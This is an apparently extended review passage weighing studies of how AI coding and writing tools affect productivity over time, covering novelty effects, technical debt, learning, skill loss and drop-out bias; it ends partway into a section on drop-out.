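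The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software published for users. The agents in the last column are tools such as Claude Code that write and edit code while the programmer supervises. Docker, a tool for running software in the same environment on different computers, involves no AI.

| Output | Copilot autocomplete (2022) | Docker (2025) | Supervised agents (2025) |
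|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +183% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +68% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +23% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +22% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +12% | +20% |

All the figures in a column refer to the same tool and the same weeks after adoption, so the passage of time cannot explain why autocomplete's effect is 228% on one measure and 10% on another. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to turn the extra code into working changes, review them and prepare a release. In their model, if AI multiplies output at one stage by A, it multiplies output at the next stage by

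G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on output from the earlier one, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human work at the later stage. The best fit to the autocomplete figures has θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25. With those values, 3.28 times as many lines of code lead to 1.54 times as many changed files. Repeating the calculation through commits, pull requests and projects gives an increase of about 9% in releases, close to the observed 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by no more than 59%. The researchers chose the constants to fit these same figures, so the close match doesn't confirm the model, but the model shows how a large gain in a coding exercise could lead to only a small gain in finished software.

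Docker is in the table because programmers often adopt new tools as they start a burst of work, and the burst can look like a benefit of the tool. Docker's adopters show much smaller increases than adopters of the agents at every stage, but larger increases in files, pull requests and releases than adopters of autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects of non-AI tools as much smaller than those of AI at every stage. Docker may itself make people more productive, so its increases may overstate the effect of the burst. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the 228% may not be due to Copilot, and it leaves little confidence in the 10%.

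The study also shows how the effect on commits changed after programmers adopted the tools. The newest tools it covers are autonomous agents, which take a task and return finished changes later. For these agents, the study counts only the commits the agent wrote, as a percentage of the programmer's previous total.

| Tool | First week | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
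| Copilot autocomplete | +87% | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Supervised agents | +259% | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Autonomous agents | +554% | +85% | +44% | +34% |

(The first week is the week of adoption, which the researchers left out of the average for weeks 1–10.)

Each effect starts high and falls, which fading novelty could explain. But people who bought GitHub Pro, a paid account with no AI features, produced 137% more commits in their first week, and their increase faded within about five weeks. Demirer and colleagues warn that experimentation and bursts of work may distort the early figures, and they prefer the estimates for weeks 21–30. A study that ended after ten weeks would have produced an estimate of 61% for autocomplete's effect instead of 36%, but the data do not show how much of the excess came from novelty.

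The timing of the later rise for supervised agents suggests that it came from better models rather than from learning. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025. There was no such rise among the earliest users of Copilot autocomplete, which kept the same underlying model throughout the study.

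Programmers who used all three kinds of tool made about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The number of new apps in the main app stores rose, but their total use in their first three months did not.

For autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues regard the 36% increase in commits they found on GitHub as consistent with the 26% increase in pull requests found in the company experiments. The results agree less well when the same measure is compared. Commits rose 36% on GitHub and 14% in the company experiments, while pull requests rose 11% on GitHub and 26% in the company experiments. The people studied also differed. The GitHub study averages each person's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones, and autocomplete increased commits by 85% in the least active quarter of programmers and 21% in the most active quarter.

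### Writing and email

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which they could use on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor so that both groups had the same inconvenience. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 40% less time. Graders who did not know which group wrote each text rated the ChatGPT group's work 0.45 standard deviations higher.

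Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again two weeks and two months later. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at work in the previous week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the shares were 42% and 27%. Introducing people to ChatGPT therefore had a lasting effect on their habits, but the surveys measured use, not output, so they can't show whether the 40% time saving lasted. Just after the experiment, the ChatGPT group was both more excited and more worried about AI than the control group, but these differences had disappeared by the two-week survey.

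*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into email, documents and video meetings and is a different product from GitHub Copilot. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, 11% of their usual 11.7 hours. Those who used the tool in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. These regular users also finished documents about 5% sooner, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change, and their time in meetings hardly changed. Dillon and colleagues note that the effect on documents is far smaller than in the writing experiment.

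That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two studies timed different things. The writing experiment measured time spent writing. The trial at the 66 firms measured the time from a document's creation to its completion, including nights and waits for colleagues. That time averaged 187 hours, or nearly eight days. Workers who regularly used Word spent 1.6 hours a week in it and completed 0.76 documents a week, or roughly two hours in Word per document. Cutting those two hours by 40% would shorten the 187 hours by less than one. The standard error for regular users was 14 hours, far too large for the trial to detect such a small change.

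Total time in Word is a better test, and its result is less favourable to AI. If regular users had written the same documents 40% faster, they would have spent about 0.65 fewer hours a week in Word. Their time instead rose by 0.24 hours, with a standard error of 0.21, so a fall of 0.65 hours is very unlikely. But they may have written more, and they used Copilot less in Word than in email or meetings. Noy and Zhang had expected smaller gains in real jobs because the tasks in their experiment suited short, self-contained instructions and required no knowledge of a particular company.

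Weekly use of Microsoft 365 Copilot fell as curiosity faded, from a peak of 55% of workers at the start to about 37% in the last two months. But the time savings on email appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. Perhaps the people who stopped using the tool had not been saving much time with it. A fall in the number of users is therefore poor evidence that the average benefit is shrinking.

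### Ordering the studies by length

Two more trials make it harder to attribute the differences in gains to study length. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a randomised trial at a large company that, like the Upwork experiment, timed programmers on a set task. Those with AI were about 21% faster. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which programmers using Copilot completed tasks 42% faster than the control group. The table lists these and the earlier results by study length. In it, "faster" means taking less time, and extra pull requests are converted into time saved on each.

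| Study | Length | What researchers measured | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One task | A small web server | 56% |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | One task | A set task at a large company | 21% |
| ANZ Bank experiment | Six weeks | Programming tasks | 42% |
| Cui and colleagues | Two to eight months | Pull requests at three companies | 21% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Weeks 21–30 of use | Pull requests on GitHub | 10% |

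The largest saving comes from a short experiment and the smallest from the longest period of use, but savings don't fall steadily in between. The gap between the two single-task trials is as large as the gap between the Upwork experiment and the months of work at three companies. Differences in tasks, people and tools can therefore produce a gap that large even when duration is the same.

To measure the effect of time, researchers must test comparable people both early and late, on the same kind of task, with the same tool and the same measure of output. Noy and Zhang could almost have done this. Two months after their experiment, 83% of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and giving both groups another half-hour writing task could have shown whether the 40% saving had changed. The control group would still have been an imperfect comparison, because 27% of its members were by then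 using ChatGPT in their own jobs.

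## Do early gains fade?

Studies that follow the same projects or people for months can show whether AI's benefits wear off. The clearest example of gains fading comes from open-source software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor and found a surge in new code that ended within two months.

### A surge after adopting Cursor

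There is no public record of who uses Cursor, but some projects keep a settings file with instructions for its AI. He, Miller and colleagues searched GitHub for these files and treated the date a project first added one as its adoption date. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers excluded toy projects by requiring at least ten stars, which are bookmarks from other GitHub users. Even so, half of the remaining projects had three contributors or fewer.

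For each adopter they looked for up to three projects in the same programming language that had not adopted Cursor but, judging by their age and recent activity, had been about as likely to. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects. They then used a form of difference-in-differences:

1. They took only the months without Cursor, meaning every month of the comparison projects and the months before adoption in the others. From these they estimated each project's normal output, the effect of each calendar month, and the effects of features such as the project's size and number of contributors.
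2. They used these estimates to predict what each adopting project would have produced without Cursor.
3. They compared the actual output with the prediction and averaged the differences by the number of months since adoption.

Suppose a project normally makes 40 commits a month, and activity in the comparison projects falls by 10% in August. The prediction for August is 36 commits. If the project has adopted Cursor and makes 54, the estimated effect is +50%.

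In the month of adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted. Commits were 55% above prediction in the first month and 14.5% above in the second. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain. Averaged over all the months after adoption, lines added were up 29% and commits 3%, though the commit gain could easily be chance. A study that stopped after one month would have reported a gain in lines added several times larger than the 29% average.

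Static-analysis warnings, which automatic checkers issue when code looks faulty, insecure or untidy, also rose by 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Both stayed high after the surge in output ended.

### Did messy code cause the slowdown?

He, Miller and colleagues argue that the surge partly undermined itself. Programmers call the future cost of hasty work technical debt, because someone eventually has to untangle the code before adding to it. To test this idea, the researchers fitted a second model relating each project's complexity to the number of lines it added a month later. In that model, Cursor multiplies the lines added by 2.84 if complexity stays the same. If complexity grows to c times its earlier level, the combined effect is

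lines added with Cursor ÷ lines added without it = 2.84 × c^(−0.718)

By the paper's own coefficient, a doubling of complexity cuts new code by 39%, not the 64.5% the paper reports. Complexity rose by only 42%, which cuts new code by 22%. The projects should still have been adding about 2.2 times as many lines as without Cursor. Complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. The same calculation for the rise in warnings gives a cut of 14%.

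The researchers accept that technical debt probably doesn't explain the whole decline in output. The rise in complexity is also less certain than that decline. When they repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, the surge in output faded under both, but with one of them they estimated the change in complexity at −4% (standard error 11 points) and found no rise in warnings.

The early gain may also have faded because projects became inactive, as many open-source projects do. When the researchers kept only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten, the gain was smaller but still faded, so inactive projects probably don't explain the whole pattern. A general slowdown remains possible, because a project that drops from 100 commits a month to 12 meets both thresholds.

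One-off bursts of work are harder to exclude. Someone who installs Cursor to build a large new feature would have written a lot of code that month anyway. The adopting projects were not unusually busy two to six months before adoption, but a burst that began in the month of adoption would not show up in that earlier period. Demirer and colleagues found a short-lived surge of this kind among buyers of GitHub Pro, which has no AI features. The Cursor study has no such comparison, so some of its first-month surge may not have been caused by AI.

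The researchers also suggest that the gains faded because people got excited about Cursor, became frustrated and abandoned it. A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not that anyone was still using it in month four. The researchers therefore looked separately at months in which someone edited the file again, which suggests continued use. These were about a third of the months after adoption, and the gain in output persisted in them. This supports the idea that much of the fading came from people giving up on the tool. But anyone editing the settings is probably also working on the project that month, so output would be higher than average even if Cursor did nothing.

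The gain still faded in projects where the people who had edited the settings file made at least 80% of the commits. Either these people stopped using Cursor too, or the benefit shrank even for those who kept using it. The data don't show which, because they include no record of use.

Under the earlier model of benefit over time, the Cursor results look like a large novelty boost on top of a steady-state effect near zero. However, a burst of work followed by abandonment would produce the same curve. The study is good evidence that output at adoption does not reliably predict output three months later, at least in small projects where anyone can stop using a tool whenever they like. It is much weaker evidence that AI becomes less useful to the people who keep using it.

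### Coding agents and earlier AI tools

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to autonomous coding agents. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. They also separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that already had settings files for an AI code editor or assistant such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The results for these two kinds of project were very different:

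| Estimated effect of adopting agents | No earlier AI tool | Earlier AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, average after adoption | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added, average after adoption | +77% | −6% |
| Commits, early months | +111% in the first month | +16% to +28% in the first three months |
| Lines added, later months | +49% to +109% through month six | −61% by month six |
| Complexity, average after adoption | +35% | +43% |

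Projects new to AI had a large initial surge, as the Cursor adopters did, but kept a substantial gain for six months. Projects that had already used AI tools had a small gain that disappeared. The difference between the two groups' average effects on lines added is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results also count against technical debt as the main cause of fading. Complexity rose by similar amounts in both kinds of project. In the projects new to AI, complexity was 49% higher by the fifth month, a larger rise than the average in the Cursor study, yet these projects were still adding far more code than predicted.

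Agarwal and colleagues think that projects with earlier tools had already collected most of the gain from AI. If they are right, novelty explains little of the difference, and agents look less useful in these projects because AI was already speeding up the work they are compared with. But the projects also differed in other ways. Those with earlier tools had a median of 740 pull requests, compared with 122 in the others, and busier projects may be slower to review and accept an agent's work. The estimates for projects with earlier tools are also imprecise because there were only 73 comparison projects. Their average effect on lines added could plausibly be anywhere from −35% to +36%.

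The lasting gain in projects new to AI should be read with caution, because the study included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents. This rule removed projects that tried an agent once or twice and gave up, where a gain would be most likely to vanish. The six-month figure also comes mainly from earlier adopters, since many projects started using agents in June or July 2025 and the data end in November.

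### Ten months at one company

Employees can't always abandon a tool as easily as volunteers can. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

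The average active developer's output slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use by individual developers may not explain the whole increase, because output also rose among people who weren't recorded as using AI. To isolate the effect of starting to use AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started with the change among colleagues over the same months. The comparison covered the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom never appeared in the logs of AI use.

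| Months after first using AI | Main estimate | Stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +27% | +14% |
| 3 | +32% | +22% |
| 6 | +27% | +16% |
| 9 | +41% | +21% |

The stricter comparison uses only colleagues who had not yet started using AI, and the same statistical method as the main analysis of Cursor. In both comparisons, output rises in the first month and then stays roughly level, with no sign of the collapse seen in open-source projects. But the stricter estimates from the sixth month onwards are not statistically distinguishable from zero. By early 2026 almost everyone had started using AI, which left few people to compare them with.

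He, Agarwal and colleagues emphasise growth more than this table does. They describe a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI, followed by further gains that bring the total to about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Their account is compatible with the table because the later growth depends on how much AI-written code a developer has accumulated, which predicts it better than time since adoption does. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more because they have more work to do, so these differences don't show how much a light user would gain by using it more.

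Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which the researchers estimate accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. But pressure from the target may have kept people using AI after their curiosity had worn off.

Better tools may also have hidden some fading. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and many observers considered both large advances in programming. If novelty was wearing off while the models improved, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each release and found no significant change. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the second release, so the researchers could easily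 have missed a change. The table shows that the benefit lasted nine months while the tools were changing, which is not the same as the long-run effect of a single model.

The extra code also put pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Some of the gain could still disappear if unread code causes trouble later. There was little sign of that up to April 2026, since the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes had not risen.

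### Whether people keep using AI

Abandonment is central to the Cursor results, so it helps to know how often people stop using AI and whether their opinion of it changes. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Of the 158 eligible respondents to the first survey, 95 also answered the second.

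Daily use of AI assistants was stable, at 57% of all respondents in the first survey and 61% in the second. In each survey, 84% rated their productivity as better with AI. Among the 95 people who answered both surveys, 77% gave the same productivity rating each time, and nobody switched to saying that AI had made them less productive.

The engineers' experience of the work got worse in some respects. Vella and Blincoe asked how AI affected mental effort, concentration and the speed of feedback. The share who said AI had worsened at least one of these rose from 14% to 27%, and loss of concentration was the most common complaint. Ratings of feedback improved, though, and average ratings for mental effort and concentration worsened by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The share of engineers whose main concern was whether AI-written code would be easy to maintain rose from 3% to 19%,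 which fits the rise in complexity in open-source projects.

The study is poorly suited to detecting novelty effects or abandonment. Everyone in the matched group was already using AI at the first survey, so for many the early excitement may have passed. Both surveys also excluded anyone who said they weren't using an AI assistant, including people who had given up on it. The 63 people who didn't return resembled the rest in role, experience, country and three other characteristics, but Vella and Blincoe did not report whether those 63 had been less happy with AI at the start.

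A much larger dataset has the same weakness. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined activity logs from code editors made by JetBrains, covering October 2022 to October 2024. They compared 400 users of the company's AI assistant with 400 people who never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 every month among AI users, compared with 75 among non-users. The number of deletions grew by 102 a month among AI users, compared with about 8 among non-users.

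The way the study chose its groups could explain some of this apparent growth in AI's benefit. To count as an AI user, a person had to use the assistant every month from April to October 2024, so anyone who tried it and stopped was left out. This rule also meant that AI users were active throughout the last seven months. Non-users only had to be active in the first and last months of the study, and could do little in between, so their typing would tend to grow more slowly even if AI made no difference. Sergeyuk and colleagues also fitted one straight line to the whole two years instead of measuring from the date when each person started using AI, so the analysis could not have shown a surge followed by a decline.

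Office workers in government trials seem to have lost interest more readily. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff who had Microsoft 365 Copilot for 14 weeks in 2024. Before the trial, 75% expected it to be useful for some of their tasks and 6% expected little or no use, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. Afterwards, 59% said they had found little or no use for it. By the end, about a quarter reported using it frequently. The evaluation, as quoted in IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*, attributed reduced use to the gap between expectations and reality.

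These figures compare what people expected with what they experienced, so they show disappointment more clearly than a decline in benefit. Participants in the AI arm of the eight-week biology trial also lost confidence in the models. Low use is even weaker evidence of fading. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reported that two-thirds of participants in a separate trial across the Australian federal government used Copilot "a few times a week" or less. They may have lost interest, or they may never have had more than a few suitable tasks a week.

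Weekly records can distinguish between these possibilities if the people in them are typical. The UK's Department for Business and Trade tracked the percentage of Copilot licences used each week during a pilot in late 2024. However, about 70% of the participants were volunteers, and people who ask for a tool may take longer to tire of it than colleagues who receive it unasked. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, staff were largely satisfied but the pilot found no evidence of productivity gains, so satisfaction, like use, is a poor substitute for measured output. In the trial at 66 large firms, fewer people used Copilot over time, but the time savings on email lasted.

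## Do people gain more from AI with practice?

Much of the fading seen in open-source projects may come from people who gave up on a tool. Those who keep using AI may get better at it, but a short trial measures them while they are still learning. They have to find out which jobs AI does well, how to describe a job to it and how closely to check its answers. Users spend these hours only once, but in a short trial the hours count against AI. Employers may adapt even more slowly. Earlier research, cited by He and colleagues in their study of the company that aimed to double its engineers' output, found that the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and built up new skills. A trial lasting a few weeks ends before much of that can happen.

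### Customer support with an AI assistant

The best evidence on how gains develop over months comes from a study of technical support by text chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from American small businesses about their software. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

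The assistant was given to 1,636 agents, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the training, so members of the same team started in different months. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents with and without the assistant in the same month.

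The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, or about 0.30, from an average of 1.97. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level until the data ended. Software improvements probably weren't hiding a decline in the gain, because agents who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

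Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment on customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, also found faster service and higher customer ratings with AI.

Agents' behaviour changed in some ways even though the average stayed level. Agents followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average. The third who followed the fewest at first started below 20%, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. Individual agents' rates rose too, so the increase didn't come only from reluctant users leaving. But following more suggestions did not always bring a larger benefit. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although the assistant didn't make them more productive and slightly lowered the quality of their work.

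For new employees, the advantage of having AI grew over several months. They began by solving about 1.8 problems per hour, with or without the assistant. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. A trial on their first day would have missed nearly all of this difference. These figures are simple averages of different people, and the later ones include only those who stayed. About 60% of workers in such jobs leave each year, according to industry estimates, and the assistant made newer workers less likely to leave.

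Outages of the assistant provided an unplanned test of what the agents had learned. When the assistant was working, chats took 10% to 15% less time than before the agents had it. During outages, when many agents got no suggestions, chats still took 15% to 25% less time. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster in an outage than before they got it, but those with three months' experience were clearly faster. Agents who had followed many suggestions from the start improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. This suggests that people learned good replies from the assistant and kept using them.

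The size of the effect is doubtful, though. Taken literally, the figures mean that agents worked faster when the AI was off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and that customers may have brought different kinds of problems during outages.

### Ten sessions with a writing tool

In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) examined whether people still find an AI tool useful once they are used to it. Twelve computer-science researchers, nearly all of them PhD students, used a tool based on GPT-4 to write opening posts for Twitter threads explaining technical topics to the public. Each had ten sessions of about 20 minutes over three weeks and filled in a survey after each one. A thirteenth person left after the first day for personal reasons.

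After the seventh and tenth sessions, Long and colleagues asked participants when they had fully understood the tool. On average, they said it took 4.27 sessions, or about 1.4 hours of use. Ratings of the tool's usefulness averaged 5.47 out of 7 before that point and 6.32 after it. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to participants learning to edit the instructions that the tool sent to GPT-4. Ratings of this feature rose, while ratings of the seven steps of the writing process did not change. Ratings of overall usefulness then levelled off, at 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third.

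These ratings are reasonable evidence that participants did not tire of the tool within three weeks. They can't show that its benefit grew, because there was no control arm and ten rounds of practice at writing such posts might have made the work go better even without AI. Participants may also have rated the tool generously because a researcher sat in on four of the ten sessions.

The size of the rise depends partly on one participant who never felt familiar with the tool. Long and colleagues counted all of this person's sessions as "before familiarisation", where they make up ten of the 57. If this person's ratings averaged 4, for example, the other participants' ratings would have averaged about 5.8 before familiarisation and risen by about 0.5 points, compared with 0.85 when this person is included.

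### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

Self-reports can be wrong about whether AI helps at all, even when there are many of them. The clearest example is METR's trial, which found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and each task took about two hours. When AI was allowed, the programmers mainly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

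Becker and colleagues collected predictions from the programmers and from outside experts, and asked the programmers again at the end.

| Source of estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, before starting | −24% |
| The programmers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

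The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer. The plain averages differed by even more, 34%, but the jobs that chance assigned to AI were slightly harder. To correct for this, the researchers used each programmer's forecast, made before the assignment, of how long a job would take without AI. They fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

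where AI is 1 if the job allowed it and 0 if not. The coefficient β compares jobs that the programmers had expected to take equally long. A value of about 0.174 corresponds to the 19% slowdown, since e^0.174 is about 1.19.

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the programmers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. The slowdown was larger on work they already knew well, where they needed less help.

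A job that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers' estimate at the end of the trial implied 48 minutes. They were not generally bad at judging time, because the jobs they expected to be long usually were (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6). Perhaps AI made the work feel easier. Some participants said working with it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

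This result undermines surveys that ask programmers about their own productivity. In a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had made them more productive. They may be right, but METR's participants would have said the same. Wrongly believing that a tool saves time could also hold back learning, because it gives people little reason to change how they use the tool.

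### Had the programmers learned to use Cursor?

The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that most of the trial's participants were still at the bottom of a steep learning curve. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The one participant recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with it was roughly 25% faster with AI.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that programmers gained more from AI with practice. Programmers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each person's earliest jobs with AI, up to the first eight, also made little difference. When the researchers grouped jobs by the programmer's total hours with Cursor, they saw no clear improvement during the first 50 hours. They found a 25% gain beyond 50 hours, but it came from a single person. After publication, a second programmer told the researchers that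 they had misreported their own experience and had already used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This person was slower with AI, and including their jobs moves the estimate for experienced users to about zero.

However, the trial was too short to test for slow learning. The 16 programmers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed, an average of 8.5 each, so removing each person's first eight leaves very little data. At two hours per job, a typical newcomer to Cursor would have finished with about 17 hours of practice. The trial provides evidence against the idea that people gain more from AI after a few days of practice, but almost no evidence about whether they gain more after months.

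Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, replied to Willison. His main point was that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial's results differed from those of earlier trials, some of which found gains among people with no more experience of their tools. The freelancers on Upwork, for instance, had only a one-minute introduction to Copilot. Rush added that more than 90% of METR's programmers already had reasonable experience of giving instructions to language models, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill. Most also used VSCode, the editor on which Cursor is based.

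These are good reasons to doubt that inexperience was the main cause of the slowdown, but more practice might still have helped. Getting acceptable changes to a huge project with unwritten rules out of an AI system may take far more skill than getting a small new program. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, and said the trial provided little evidence about them. METR's later experiment didn't resolve this, because so many programmers avoided working without AI.

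### Do experienced users succeed more often?

Companies that sell AI have records of people with far more practice. Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing conversations on the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country. Improvements in the models over time don't explain the gap, because all the conversations took place in the same week.

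Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the measure may not match how much the user benefited. Anthropic also notes that early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and that people who signed up long ago and then left are missing from the data.

Drop-out alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 50 succeed in 80% of their conversations and 50 in 60%, and nobody improves. The new users' average is 70%. If half of the less successful group leave within six months, the remaining 75 people average (50 × 80 + 25 × 60) ÷ 75, or about 73%. Experienced users then appear to do about 3 points better than new users.

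To measure learning, researchers have to follow the same people over time. He and colleagues did so at the company with the productivity target, where the gain grew as developers gained experience with AI. But the company's logs don't record which model each developer used, so better models could explain the growth. The customer-support study also followed individuals, and it found no sign that newer versions of the assistant helped more. The average gain in that study hardly grew after the second month. But choosing between suggested replies probably takes less skill than directing an AI system through a large programming job.

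### Losing practice without AI

Measured uplift can also grow because people get worse at working without AI. Rush raised this in reply to the idea of repeating the trial with very experienced AI users. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes alone and 50 with AI, a saving of 17%. A year later the job still takes 50 minutes with AI, but the programmer is out of practice and needs 75 minutes alone. The measured saving would then be 33%.

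This affects any study that switches the same people between working with and without AI. Let A be a person's performance with AI, B their unaided performance before they ever used it, and k the change in unaided performance that using AI has caused. The study measures

A − (B + k)

If people have lost skill, k is negative and the measured uplift is larger than A − B. If they have learned something from AI, k is positive and the measured uplift is smaller. The customer-support agents may have learned from AI in this way. If the company had switched the assistant on and off for agents with three months' experience, it might have found no benefit, even though the assistant had helped to make them faster.

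An employer deciding whether to cancel its AI licences needs to know how well its staff would work without AI now, given any skills they may have lost. An economist measuring how much AI has raised output needs to compare users with people who have never used it, who are becoming hard to find among programmers.

An experiment in high-school mathematics shows how large this effect could be. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned roughly 1,000 students to practise with GPT-4 or without AI. The students with GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. If the control group's score is set to 100 both times, the GPT-4 group scored 148 with AI and 83 without it. Comparing those two scores would give an uplift of 78% (148 ÷ 83 = 1.78) instead of 48%. The 78% is only an illustration,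 because the practice problems and the exam were different tests. An AI tutor that gave more structured support largely avoided the drop in exam scores, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

The students were learning new material, so they probably failed to gain skill rather than losing it, and the effect on an experienced programmer may be much smaller. Other experiments found effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it. In another, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how years of using AI affect a professional's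 skills.

People who are used to AI may also give up sooner without it. In an experiment described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems with or without AI. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave both groups the same problems. Those who had used AI did worse and were less persistent. In a second experiment, persistence fell mainly among people who had used AI to get answers directly, though they chose to use it that way and may have been less motivated to begin with. If the same happens in studies of programmers, habitual AI users will abandon more of the jobs they have to do without AI, and those jobs will have no completion time to compare.

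## How does drop-out bias an estimate, and what can analysis repair?

A study loses one result when a participant abandons a task, and all of that participant's remaining results when they leave the study. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for these losses, and can more often show how large the error might be. Nearly all of these methods depend on an assumption about the missing results.

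### Losses before and after assignment

A study can lose people or tasks in four ways. Some people never join, often because they might have to work without AI. Others join but withhold certain tasks, as many programmers did in METR's later experiment. After assignment, people may drop out, or they may stay but not finish some of their tasks.

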